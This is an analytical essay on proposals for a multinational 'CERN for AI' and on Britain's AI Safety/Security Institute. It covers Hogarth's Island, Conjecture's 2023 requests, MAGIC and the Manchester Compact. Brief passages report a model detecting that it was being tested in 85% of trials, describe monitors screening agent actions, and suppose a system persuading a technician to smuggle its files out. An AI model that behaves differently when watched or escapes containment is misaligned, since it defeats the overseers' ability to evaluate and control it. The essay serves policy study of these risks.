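# A UK body to coordinate the international response to AI risk, and a multinational "CERN for AI"

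## Where the proposal came from

In July 2023 Conjecture, a small AI company in London, published a list of requests to a new British government body, the Foundation Model Taskforce. It wanted the Taskforce to help the Foreign Office work with other governments on the risks of AI, and to help set up international institutions for this work. The most ambitious of these was a "CERN for AI", a secure laboratory that several states would supervise and that would take research on the most powerful AI away from private companies. CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, runs the world's largest particle physics laboratory, near Geneva. A group of European states founded it in 1954, and its member states still fund and govern it together.

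People have used the phrase "CERN for AI" for quite different schemes, and RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts. Conjecture took its version from an essay an investor had written three months earlier.

### Hogarth's Island

The Financial Times published Ian Hogarth's *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* in April 2023. Hogarth had backed more than 50 AI start-ups since 2014 and held a small stake in Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. He also co-wrote a widely read annual report on the state of AI and had personal ties to the people running the industry.

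Hogarth says it began at a London dinner that February, where he asked a prominent researcher how far off artificial general intelligence (AGI) was. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Hogarth used a more demanding definition, a system that can perform any task humans can and produce new scientific knowledge. The researcher said it was possible "from now onwards", though others thought it was decades away. Hogarth was angry that a handful of private companies were making decisions that might affect everyone alive, with no democratic oversight.

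Those companies had a great deal of money. In 2012 there was one AGI start-up, DeepMind, with $23 million in funding; by 2023 at least eight organisations had raised $20 billion between them. They also had far more compute, the processing power that goes into training and running AI. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the single steps of arithmetic that a computer performs. By Hogarth's figures the largest run of 2012 took about 10¹⁶ FLOP and the largest of 2022 about 10²⁴, a rise of a hundred million times. (He glossed the unit as operations per second, which is a computer's speed. For a training run the total is what counts: a thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second need about twelve days to reach 10²⁴.)

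Work on controlling these systems lagged far behind. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and Hogarth illustrated it with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The United Nations asks an AGI to make the oceans less acidic, and specifies that the by-products must be non-toxic and harmless to fish. The AGI finds a catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. In 2021 Hogarth and his co-author had counted fewer than 100 alignment researchers across the leading companies. These researchers made up 2 per cent of the staff at DeepMind and about 7 per cent at OpenAI.

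Hogarth thought Anthropic was "locked in the same race" even though 42 per cent of its team worked on alignment. I think much of his argument that better intentions inside companies will not end the race rests on this example, because even a company with that many people on safety cannot step out of it.

Hogarth's remedy was a thought experiment he called the Island. Experts trying to build "God-like AI" would work in a highly secure facility whose computers had no connection to outside networks. All other attempts to build such AI would be illegal. Whatever the experts made could be sold "off-island" only once it was "provably safe". Narrower AI would instead face something like the trials that drug regulators require. He modelled the stricter rules on the treatment of gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous. Governments have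 at times halted such research after laboratory accidents.

He pointed to CERN as a working example of this kind of institution, arguing that it showed states can take the profit motive out of potentially dangerous research and hand the work to an intergovernmental organisation. CERN is a more limited precedent for the Island than this suggests. It does show that states can run expensive research together for decades, but they had no particle physics industry to take over, no law forbids anyone else to build a collider, and CERN publishes its results. Gain-of-function research is a closer precedent for the ban, although the moratoria on it were temporary.

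The release condition is also stricter than it looks. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists could calculate that the bomb was almost certain not to set the atmosphere on fire. Hogarth thought nobody could make an equivalent calculation for a large language model, because the field was still largely "pre-scientific". On a strict reading, then, nothing would leave the Island until someone worked out how to do so.

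The phrase "God-like AI" is also ambiguous. Hogarth used it as a replacement for "AGI", but he described a superintelligent machine that develops without supervision and can transform the world around it. An AGI that matched people at most intellectual work could fall well short of that. A criminal law would need a more precise term than an essay does, because companies have to know beforehand which projects are illegal.

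It is hard to tell how literally he meant all this. He conceded that the Island might sound like *Jurassic Park*, yet near the end of the essay he backed "a practical plan to transform these companies into a Cern-like organisation". He did not say where the site would be, who would pay for it or which states would sign, only that any such solution would take extraordinary coordination between laboratories and nations. Some researchers rejected the premise that AI is existentially dangerous. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, regarded such talk as "hype" that helps companies attract capital. In October 2026 about 400 scientists revived the idea of an air gap, asking developers to isolate frontier models from outside networks at first, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

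### Sunak's plan and the Taskforce

Separately, the British government committed £100 million to the Taskforce on 24 April 2023. Its *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* lists the original aims as "sovereign" British capability in AI, wide adoption across the economy, and safety and reliability. Ministers planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on procurement for public services. The sum was well under one per cent of the $20 billion of private investment that Hogarth counted.

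In early June, as Prime Minister Rishi Sunak prepared to visit President Joe Biden in Washington, the press reported that he would propose an international summit, a global watchdog and a research body similar to CERN. Eastern Mirror's *UK PM Rishi Sunak planning global AI watchdog* (2023) cited a report in *The Times* that the watchdog might be based in London and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors the use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not use it for military purposes. Fox News attributed the report of a "CERN for AI" to the *Financial Times*.

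Accounts of that third idea differ. Diana Villiers Negroponte, in the Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden*, placed the research body under CERN itself, while Fox News described something similar to CERN, which would mean a new organisation. The second version is more likely, since it fits the other reporting from that week. Sajid Javid, a former chancellor, favoured having both a regulator and a research body. According to Information Age's *Rishi Sunak lobbying for launch of UK-hosted global AI regulator*, he supported the CERN model because it would offer a "very controlled environment", which is closer to Hogarth's Island than to CERN itself.

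The UK government's official announcement of 7 June, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, included the summit but not the watchdog or the laboratory. It named OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic as the three most advanced "frontier AI labs"; frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The next day, Biden said that the United States looked to Britain to "lead the effort", as LBC's *US looking to UK to lead the effort on AI regulation talks* (2023) reported. Neither leader had committed to a joint laboratory.

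On 18 June the government made Hogarth chair of the Taskforce, reporting directly to Sunak and the technology secretary. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the Taskforce would now carry out safety research before the summit and inform work on "international guardrails", such as shared standards and infrastructure. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. Companies had promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models, but its announced remit did not include the power to close a private laboratory or negotiate a treaty.

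### Conjecture's request

Conjecture's *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* (2023) came out on 21 July, five weeks after Hogarth's appointment. It said the Taskforce should support the Foreign Office in its dealings with international partners, with the ambitious goal of a "CERN for AI" modelled on Hogarth's Island, "to remove research on powerful, autonomous AI systems away from private firms". The research would move to a highly secure facility with multinational backing and supervision. Hogarth now chaired the Taskforce, so Conjecture was in effect asking him to carry out his own thought experiment.

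Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour had founded Conjecture in 2022 as a for-profit company for alignment research. A profile on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists venture capital from Patrick and John Collison and Sam Bankman-Fried, among others. So a private AI company was asking the state to take the most advanced AI research away from private AI companies. Leahy, its chief executive, and Hogarth both signed the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In 2026, as Conjecture wound down, Leahy became US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the risk of human extinction from AI. According to its *About Us* page, ControlAI has drafted bills for Britain and the United States. ControlAI says its American staff, under Leahy, brief members of Congress on the case for a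 worldwide ban on superintelligence.

Only one sentence of the 2023 paper was about the facility. Most of the rest was about what Britain could do at home. Conjecture proposed two compute thresholds, which gave regulators a measurable limit that the Island lacked. Companies whose training runs reached the lower "Frontier Threshold" would have to accept close monitoring, reporting and regular audits. Runs at or above the higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal by default. An inspector can estimate the FLOP in a planned run before it starts, but cannot check a project for God-like AI, which does not exist yet. Compute is only a proxy for danger, though, and Conjecture expected that governments might have to lower both thresholds as algorithms became more efficient.

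Conjecture proposed stopping the training of dangerous models rather than only forbidding their release, because it saw the finished model itself as the hazard. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. If a regulator forbids only the release, the developer can still use the model internally or deploy it in another country, and a spy could steal it or a careless employee could leak it. Conjecture therefore wanted evaluators to test partly trained versions and end the run if one failed. It did not fully trust the tests, because evaluators find only the abilities that their prompts happen to bring out.

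Conjecture softened Hogarth's requirement for proof of safety. It would let governments relax the prohibition given "sufficient evidence" and credible plans for predicting and controlling what a system could do. The Horizon Threshold was a request to a British body about companies operating in Britain, while Hogarth's ban covered attempts anywhere outside the multinational facility. Presumably that facility would be the only place where runs above the threshold could continue, but Conjecture did not spell this out. The fullest published design for such a laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), followed later in 2023. The Taskforce later became what is now the UK AI Security Institute.

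For the proposal to succeed, a good deal has to go right:

- A British body has to be able to bring other governments to act together, with expertise and persuasion as its main tools.
- Moving the research into one facility has to make it safer. A race can continue inside a public laboratory, and a monopoly can make its own mistakes.
- The ban on rival work has to hold in every country with enough compute to break it, which requires some way for states to check on one another.
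- The site has to keep its weights away from thieves and spies, its staff have to be trustworthy, and its air gap has to contain the systems inside.
- The member states need a form of supervision that can halt dangerous work, and a division of the benefits that gives them reason to stay.
- Someone has to pay for the computers, and the private laboratories have to hand over their people and models or lose them.
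- The United States and China have to accept the arrangement, or it has to work without one of them.

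## How a British taskforce would coordinate other governments

Conjecture proposed that the Taskforce support the Foreign Office in talks, help found international institutions, advise other governments, and help those governments set up their own taskforces. It wanted the Taskforce to speak freely to other governments as the "top authority on AI risk", and to lend its credibility to smaller groups working on AI policy. The Taskforce would have no power over foreign states, so its influence would depend on whether their officials found it worth listening to and whether its standing with them survived changes of minister in the UK.

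### Three years, four names

The Foundation Model Taskforce soon became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November 2023 Sunak announced a British AI Safety Institute (AISI). The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a meeting earlier that year, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak recalled that the pace had surprised even them. Under Conjecture's plan, these three companies would have been the obvious ones to lose their most advanced research.

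The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave the institute an observer's mission, "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Conjecture had also wanted a statutory power to request a halt to a training run, and a register on which companies had to enter their large runs in advance. The institute began with testing and research, and it grew quickly. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and people still disagree about what changed besides the name. It now describes itself as the largest government team in the world for research on AI safety and security.

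### Supporting the Foreign Office

Diplomats who negotiate about AI need to know what current systems can do, which dangers are close, and whether anyone could check that the other side is keeping an agreement. An expert body can brief them and supply wording that engineers can put into practice. To do this, it needs early access to the models, people who can test them, and permission to combine the results with secret intelligence.

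A week before the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain published a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI to give delegates a common basis for debate. The paper drew partly on intelligence assessments, as the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* explains. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) also expected that in the first half of 2024 a handful of companies would finish training models that could bring another significant jump in capability, which gave governments a rough idea of how long they had to prepare.

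The summit produced the Bletchley Declaration, in which the signatories agreed to identify the AI risks that concerned them all and to build a shared scientific understanding of them. The blogger tomsmilton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, counts 28 countries and the European Union as signatories, including the United States and China. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, counts 29 states, presumably including the EU. Getting the United States and China to sign the same text was an achievement for Britain, but the declaration was a political commitment, so a signatory could ignore it without breaking any law.

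How much credit the experts deserve is less clear. Sunak had already decided to host an international summit before Hogarth became chair, and the Taskforce then helped improve the discussions there. That fits the supporting role Conjecture had in mind, but it makes Bletchley weak evidence that an expert body can bring governments together without a prime minister's backing.

Summits in Seoul and Paris followed. At the Seoul summit in 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had committed to identifying, assessing and managing the risks of their AI. Under these commitments the companies would continue their research, whereas Hogarth's Island would have taken it from them.

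### Founding institutions

An international institution needs a mandate from several states, a host to run it, and members that keep participating once their interests diverge. Britain has had considerable success in securing mandates and hosting.

The best example is the International AI Safety Report, a survey of what scientists know about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says the report's mandate came from the 30 nations at Bletchley. Britain commissioned the report and AISI hosted the secretariat, which published an interim version for the Seoul summit in May 2024 and the full report shortly before the Paris summit in February 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led about 100 experts in writing it. An advisory panel had representatives from 30 countries, including China and the United States, and from the UN, the EU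 and the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries.

The report covers misuse, malfunctions (including loss of control over AI) and harms to society as a whole. A negotiator can cite it instead of having to prove that the problem exists. It also shows how Britain can do the administrative work without appearing to own the conclusions, because an academic in Canada led the writing and thirty countries were represented on the panel. But agreeing on evidence commits a state to much less than agreeing to close a laboratory, and China and the United States could both support the report without giving anything up.

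The network of national institutes requires a little more of governments, and it has already come under strain. Governments created it in 2024 to share resources and test models together, and in 2025 it was still called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Rachovitsa credits Britain with leading or co-leading many of its activities, including the second and third joint testing exercises. The United States took part in neither exercise. A British and American proposal to rename the network failed.

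The country with the leading AI companies stayed out of a joint test even though it involved little money and low stakes, and it apparently faced no consequences. Members of an exclusive facility would have to shut down profitable research at home and trust the others to do the same. A host can offer good organisation and good science, but these give a powerful member little reason to stay when its government loses interest.

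Britain also contributed to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which Rachovitsa describes as the first treaty on AI. British policy helped form a consensus while states were drafting it. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, supplied the expertise for a method of assessing how an AI system affects people's rights. The experts could concentrate on the method because the negotiators had an organisation that had been producing treaties since 1949. The laboratory would have had no such organisation behind it, so someone would have had to write its founding treaty from scratch, including a ban on rival research.

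### Advising other governments and helping them copy the model

A government takes foreign advice on AI mainly when the adviser knows something the government could not find out itself. AISI produced findings of this kind in April 2026, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, told journalists that many countries were keen to learn from AISI's work. She said that Britain would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, and would publish best practice for evaluating models when the institutes met in July.

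On 25 May, the AI Security Institute announced a partnership with its Australian counterpart to collaborate on evaluation methods and share research findings. It then released parts of its evaluation software for anyone to use for free, and announced a joint statement with Germany on 30 June. The software may be the most useful of the three for a small country, which can run the tests without first negotiating an agreement.

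The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it informs policymakers "across the UK and allied governments". Conjecture had proposed advising other governments in general, without mentioning allies. Limiting this work to allies is easier to do and to defend in Parliament, because test results on a model that can break into computer systems are sensitive. But it leaves out China, which signed the Bletchley Declaration and whose cooperation any worldwide ban would need.

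The supply of advice is also precarious because AISI depends on foreign companies for the models it tests. In June 2026, American export controls cut it off from Anthropic's newest models for three weeks. In September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

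Of the four jobs, helping other countries set up taskforces seems to have gone best. It requires a working example, some staff time and another government willing to pay. By Rachovitsa's count, the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India had all set up institutes within about two years of Bletchley. Australia now has one too. Britain's was the first, but that does not prove it caused the rest, since governments were all reacting to the same technology and some would probably have built something similar anyway.

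The other countries' institutes are also weaker than Britain's. Rachovitsa considered AISI the only well-resourced institute of the eight. Other countries copied the part of Conjecture's design that companies found easiest to accept, a public body that tests models and publishes research. Conjecture wanted Britain to help found taskforces focused on the risks of AI, as partners in a coordinated response that might end with private firms giving up the work. Eight testing laboratories could help with such a response, but they could just as easily spend years comparing methods.

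### Did Britain turn away from safety in 2025?

Rachovitsa argues that AISI gave up most of its subject to match American priorities. In February 2025 Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Ministers then renamed AISI, and its website replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and removed references to unequal outcomes and harm to individual welfare. Rachovitsa defines AI security as protecting systems from outside attackers, and AI safety as covering every risk to people and society, intended or not.

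Transformer's newsletter *The AI Security era has begun*, published that week, drew the opposite conclusion from the same edits. It described them as a return to catastrophic risks after a period in which governments had crowded the same institution's work with questions of bias and ethics. It interpreted the new name mainly as an attempt to please Donald Trump. But Hogarth, still AISI's chair, said the institute would continue to take seriously the problem of "maintaining oversight and control of AGI-like systems".

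The later evidence mostly supports Hogarth. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary who oversaw the change, wrote to Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misused them. A year later his department's AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told MPs that many experts took seriously the possibility of losing control over advanced systems and that AISI was researching it. AISI was therefore still working on the danger that the Island was meant to contain. Rachovitsa's view is better supported on bias and discrimination, because the government said explicitly that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

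Britain's partners had built institutes around a shared idea of safety. Britain then changed its own institute's name and vocabulary, in good part because of Washington, which damaged the institute's ability to coordinate others. The director of South Korea's institute responded that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". A coordinator can change its mind, but the other members will wonder whether it will do so again after the next election.

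### Burnham's push in late 2026

The next change of government did alter British policy, this time towards safety. Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham's AI Question* reported that Burnham and his team, then preparing to take office, did not see AI as a priority in itself. Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026) reported that by 22 September he was telling the UN General Assembly that Britain wanted to act as an "honest broker" and draw up a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI. More than 20 national leaders had just called for binding safety measures, without American or Chinese support.

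Burnham also disbanded the science and technology department, which had housed AISI, and created a cross-government AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser. This 2026 taskforce is separate from the one Hogarth chaired. Coleman and Lawrence report in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* that Ollie Ilott, a founding director of AISI, heads it, and that the government wants it to work like the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce. The Vaccine Taskforce, which was also the model for Hogarth's taskforce, had measurable targets, its own budget and fast approval from ministers.

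In a letter dated 29 November, AISI's directors told the prime minister how far companies were already using AI to build the next generation of AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The prime minister's office published the letter on GOV.UK the next day. According to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Burnham also read its conclusion to a committee of senior MPs that day. AISI was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them.

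According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the letter said that Claude models did most of the work on 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It also said that the average OpenAI researcher was directing the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents every day. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter, adds that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged roughly 100,000 of their transcripts, and people read about 50.

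Two of the findings affect how useful AISI is to other countries. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra detected that it was being tested in 85 per cent of AISI's trials, according to ai-monitor, even though the testers had tried to disguise them. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, so foreign governments should trust a good result less than they once did. Companies also now use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them, so governments can learn about a capability long after it has begun to matter.

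Inc. Russia reports that AISI's directors acknowledged several things that might slow progress, including shortages of computing power and training data, and models' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. Much of AISI's data came from the companies' internal assessments. This is awkward for an independent adviser, but there is no obvious alternative while only the companies have access to their laboratories.

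In response, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and offered AISI's expertise to help other countries make frontier models safe. The Budget had already put another £500 million into a package ranging from testing frontier AI to protecting schools, hospitals and councils from cyber-attacks. It is unclear how much of that money will go to AISI or its work abroad.

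The AI Security Institute (AISI) is also to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. These are voluntary drafts, according to Inc. Russia, and cover monitoring advanced models, openness about automated research and managing risk. AISI had set out its approach in October. Its paper *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that it does not want to mandate requirements, and that it will work with companies and other governments on best practice that might later inform formal standards. The partners it named include its American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

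### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants its leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He has proposed four principles:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
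- AI serves the public good, in science and medicine for instance, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Reporting and independent checks are the easiest of these to turn into rules. An official can check whether a company reported an incident within a set number of days, or whether it let the inspectors in. The rules could also build on the reports companies already make to the OECD on how they follow a G7 code of conduct. The principle of human control is much harder to enforce. It states the goal of alignment research, and a government could sign it in good faith while companies on its territory built systems that nobody knew how to control. The fourth principle is so broad that hardly any state would refuse it.

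Timing is also a problem. The leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, but AISI had warned that using AI in AI research could speed up progress considerably during that year. Burnham conceded to the MPs that the world would have to move faster than his summit.

The Compact also leaves AI research in private companies. Like Sunak's summit announcement in 2023, 10 Downing Street's account of it does not include a shared laboratory. It does not prohibit private work either, and calls for companies to be transparent and responsible as they continue. The plan that Burnham is taking to the G20 would regulate private laboratories, whereas Conjecture wanted to move the research out of them. The two approaches could be compatible in the long run, because states that had spent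 some years inspecting each other's companies would be better placed to move the work to one site than states that had never tried. But supporters of an exclusive facility cannot count the Compact as a deliberate British step towards one.

### Advice and diplomacy

A national expert institute can tell negotiators what to ask for, but it cannot make a state agree or comply. Ministers can also remake AISI whenever they like. It has served three prime ministers, and the latest abolished the department above it. CERN, by contrast, rests on a convention between its member states, so a new minister in one country cannot rename it or change its purpose.

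A law could put AISI in a stronger position. According to Transformer, Kyle said in February 2025 that the government would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements compulsory. In October 2026 AISI was still describing its work as a contribution to an industry-wide effort. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, proposed in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain make transparency a condition of operating in the country. That would let Britain regulate American companies without the American government's help, provided the companies cared enough about the British market to comply.

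Coleman and Lawrence would go further and let the 2026 AI Taskforce set the Foreign Office's objectives for international negotiations on AI. The taskforce could also direct other departments. This reverses Conjecture's arrangement, in which the experts supported the diplomats. It would be faster, and it might stop diplomats from agreeing to terms that no engineer could verify. But Coleman and Lawrence want the taskforce to build up enough leverage to guarantee Britain's access to advanced AI. That mission would give it a strong motive to keep American companies happy, which would conflict with closing their laboratories.

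There is a good case for separating negotiation from evaluation. A negotiator wants an agreement and has to judge what the other side will accept, while an evaluator has to report what a model does even if the finding embarrasses an ally or ruins a summit. If the same office does both, foreign governments will suspect, sometimes correctly, that its findings are part of Britain's bargaining position. The International AI Safety Report avoided this problem by having an independent scientist lead it. AISI follows a similar rule in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which makes no policy recommendations, as the technology site DIGIT notes.

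Burnham asked AISI to publish its advice on 30 November, the day he promoted the Compact to MPs. He kept the words "highly uncertain" when he quoted the institute, but in his own press statement he described the world as "approaching a dangerous tipping point", with no such hedge. Because AISI's letter was public, anyone could compare the two. If AISI's staff had also been writing the prime minister's negotiating brief, it would have been harder to tell which judgment was theirs.

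But experts who stay out of policy can find that nobody acts on what they write, and can become remote from the people who are supposed to hold them to account. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) of the House of Commons complained in September that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting. If an institute's findings will shape foreign policy, MPs need to be able to question the people who produced them.

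Conjecture's most ambitious goal makes the conflict worse. AISI sees unreleased models largely because companies choose to share them, and a free security test from skilled people gives them some reason to do so. They would have far less reason if AISI were also working to take their research away and might use each model they shared as evidence for doing so. A treaty could give inspectors a right of entry that did not depend on the companies' goodwill, but somebody would have to negotiate it first, and the negotiators would need evidence that only the companies could provide.

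## What would move into the facility, and whether that would make research safer

Three months later, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) published the fullest design for the laboratory that Conjecture wanted, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Andrea Miotti worked at Conjecture and had written its paper for the Taskforce. The new design cites that paper and Hogarth's essay. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to do AI research above a set level of capability, and its member states would forbid everyone else to do it.

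### MAGIC's research programme

The work would begin with the largest existing models, which in 2023 were about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4. A company would normally build something bigger next, but MAGIC's researchers would stay at the same level and change the design, looking for models that are more interpretable (people can work out how they reach their answers) and more bounded (people know in advance what they cannot do). Their first goal would be a system that matches existing capability and is "provably safe". If they succeeded, they would slowly build more capable systems, but they would stop and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough whenever they could not show that a system was safe.

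Hausenloy and colleagues put safety before scale because the abilities of current models surprise even the people who build them. Some abilities become apparent only after millions of people have used a model. A model might also improve quickly during training, so MAGIC would watch each run and abort it if there were signs of danger, as the evaluators would in Conjecture's plan.

Later experience supports the argument that new models' abilities are hard to predict. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, tracks perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next fragment of a text. On a logarithmic scale, it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is now below 0.8. The decline was easy to measure, but nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which point. The latest include major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics.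 A MAGIC founded today would also run its first experiments on models more dangerous than GPT-4, because current models are already good at breaking into computers.

The paper gives two examples of safer designs. "Cognitive emulation", which Conjecture itself was pursuing, tries to make a system predictably limited by having it imitate human-like processes. The "open agency model" separates a system's picture of the world from the parts that plan and act. Hausenloy and colleagues admitted that they had little empirical evidence for safer architectures. They also expected such systems to lose to black-box models with more compute, a handicap researchers call a "safety tax". Customers in an open market would tend to buy the more capable product, so the plan combines the laboratory with a ban on its competitors.

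Narrow AI would stay outside the facility. The paper's examples are medical imaging and fraud detection, where a system does one job under supervision and people can check the results. Other cases are less clear, because the paper defines the boundary by both capability and the compute used in a training run. A compute threshold could include a very large model built for a single scientific task and exclude a small but capable general-purpose model.

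MAGIC would also build some narrow AI systems. Hausenloy and colleagues expected its first products to be scientific advances like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and suggested that general-purpose systems could come later. This is hard to reconcile with a programme that starts by redesigning GPT-4. The two could run side by side, but they would compete for staff and computers, and member governments would probably prefer a cancer drug to a more interpretable chatbot. Private companies like Google DeepMind could also legally go on building tools like AlphaFold, so MAGIC would have no monopoly on such drugs.

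### When AI does the research

In 2023, people did the AI research that Conjecture wanted to move into the facility, but by 2026 AI was doing much of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, presents an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its own models perform.

The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The 26 per cent that AISI cited in its letter to Burnham is the share of work at AL4 in August, up from almost none in February. More than 90 per cent of the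 work was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, where an AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, then build, test and deploy the solution.

The exact percentage is uncertain. Anthropic worked from internal records such as Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes the company's own warnings that no standard method exists and that using AI to grade AI's work carries risks. The trend is much harder to doubt. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment on difficult decisions about what to try next in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

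METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, then investigated how much all this was speeding Anthropic up. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought work done by AI probably accounted for most of the increase.

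In 2023, a few hundred experts, their models and their computers would have had to move into the facility. Now the tens of thousands of AI agents that run experiments for them would have to move too. A ban on large training runs might not cover the agents' work, because they could spend months improving algorithms through small runs that each fell below the threshold. Each improvement would reduce the compute needed to build a dangerous model.

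A boundary based on what a model can do would handle this better. *An international project to develop AGI*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes a draft treaty that takes this approach. Members could train very large models outside the project only if the project approved and inspectors verified that they were not giving the model the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) reports a similar "red line" from an international group of scientists, who said that no AI should improve itself without explicit human approval. Miotti later gave the problem more attention, discussing the dangers of self-improving AI in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. But companies already own models that do a good deal of AI research.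 A capability rule would have to cover those too, so governments would be confiscating or restricting existing products instead of preventing future ones.

MAGIC would also have to decide whether to use AI systems as researchers. Hausenloy and colleagues pictured "the world's leading AI experts" doing the work. A laboratory with no rivals could manage without AI help, but it would lose a great deal of labour that could go into safety. If it accepted the help, systems that nobody had proved safe would be designing the ones that were supposed to be safe. Its human staff could not check much of the work by hand. Anthropic's automatic monitor screened more than a billion decisions by its agents in August and blocked more than 20,000 of them, or about one in 47,000.

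### What "provably safe" could mean

Nobody has a proof of safety for any general-purpose AI system, so a great deal depends on what would count as one.

It could mean a mathematical proof. Engineers can prove that a small program meets its specification, for example that it never writes outside its own part of a computer's memory. With a general system, the hard part is writing the specification. In Stuart Russell's ocean example, a valid proof that the AGI had followed its instructions would not have prevented the loss of a quarter of the oxygen.

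Proving that a system cannot do a particular thing looks easier than proving that it will do no harm. Hausenloy and colleagues list "formal proofs of boundedness" among the problems that safety researchers should work on. Such a proof might establish that a system has no way to open a network connection, whatever it is trying to achieve. But the proof would cover only the routes that the mathematics describes, so it would not rule out the system persuading a technician to carry its files out of the building.

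Miotti's *Taking control*, a set of recommendations for the Bletchley summit, offers a looser reading, under which developers would have to present "affirmative evidence" that the risk of extinction stays below an acceptable threshold. This is roughly how regulators treat nuclear power stations, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Miotti complained that the companies' voluntary policies did the opposite, because they let development continue until a test revealed a danger.

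A laboratory could at least produce this kind of evidence. But somebody would have to decide how much risk is acceptable and estimate the actual risk of an event that has never happened. Miotti dismissed the companies' tests on the grounds that nobody has a complete list of dangerous scenarios or reliable ways to test for them. MAGIC's evaluators would have the same incomplete list. They would also have to test models that can detect when they are being tested, as AISI found with GPT-6.2 Astra.

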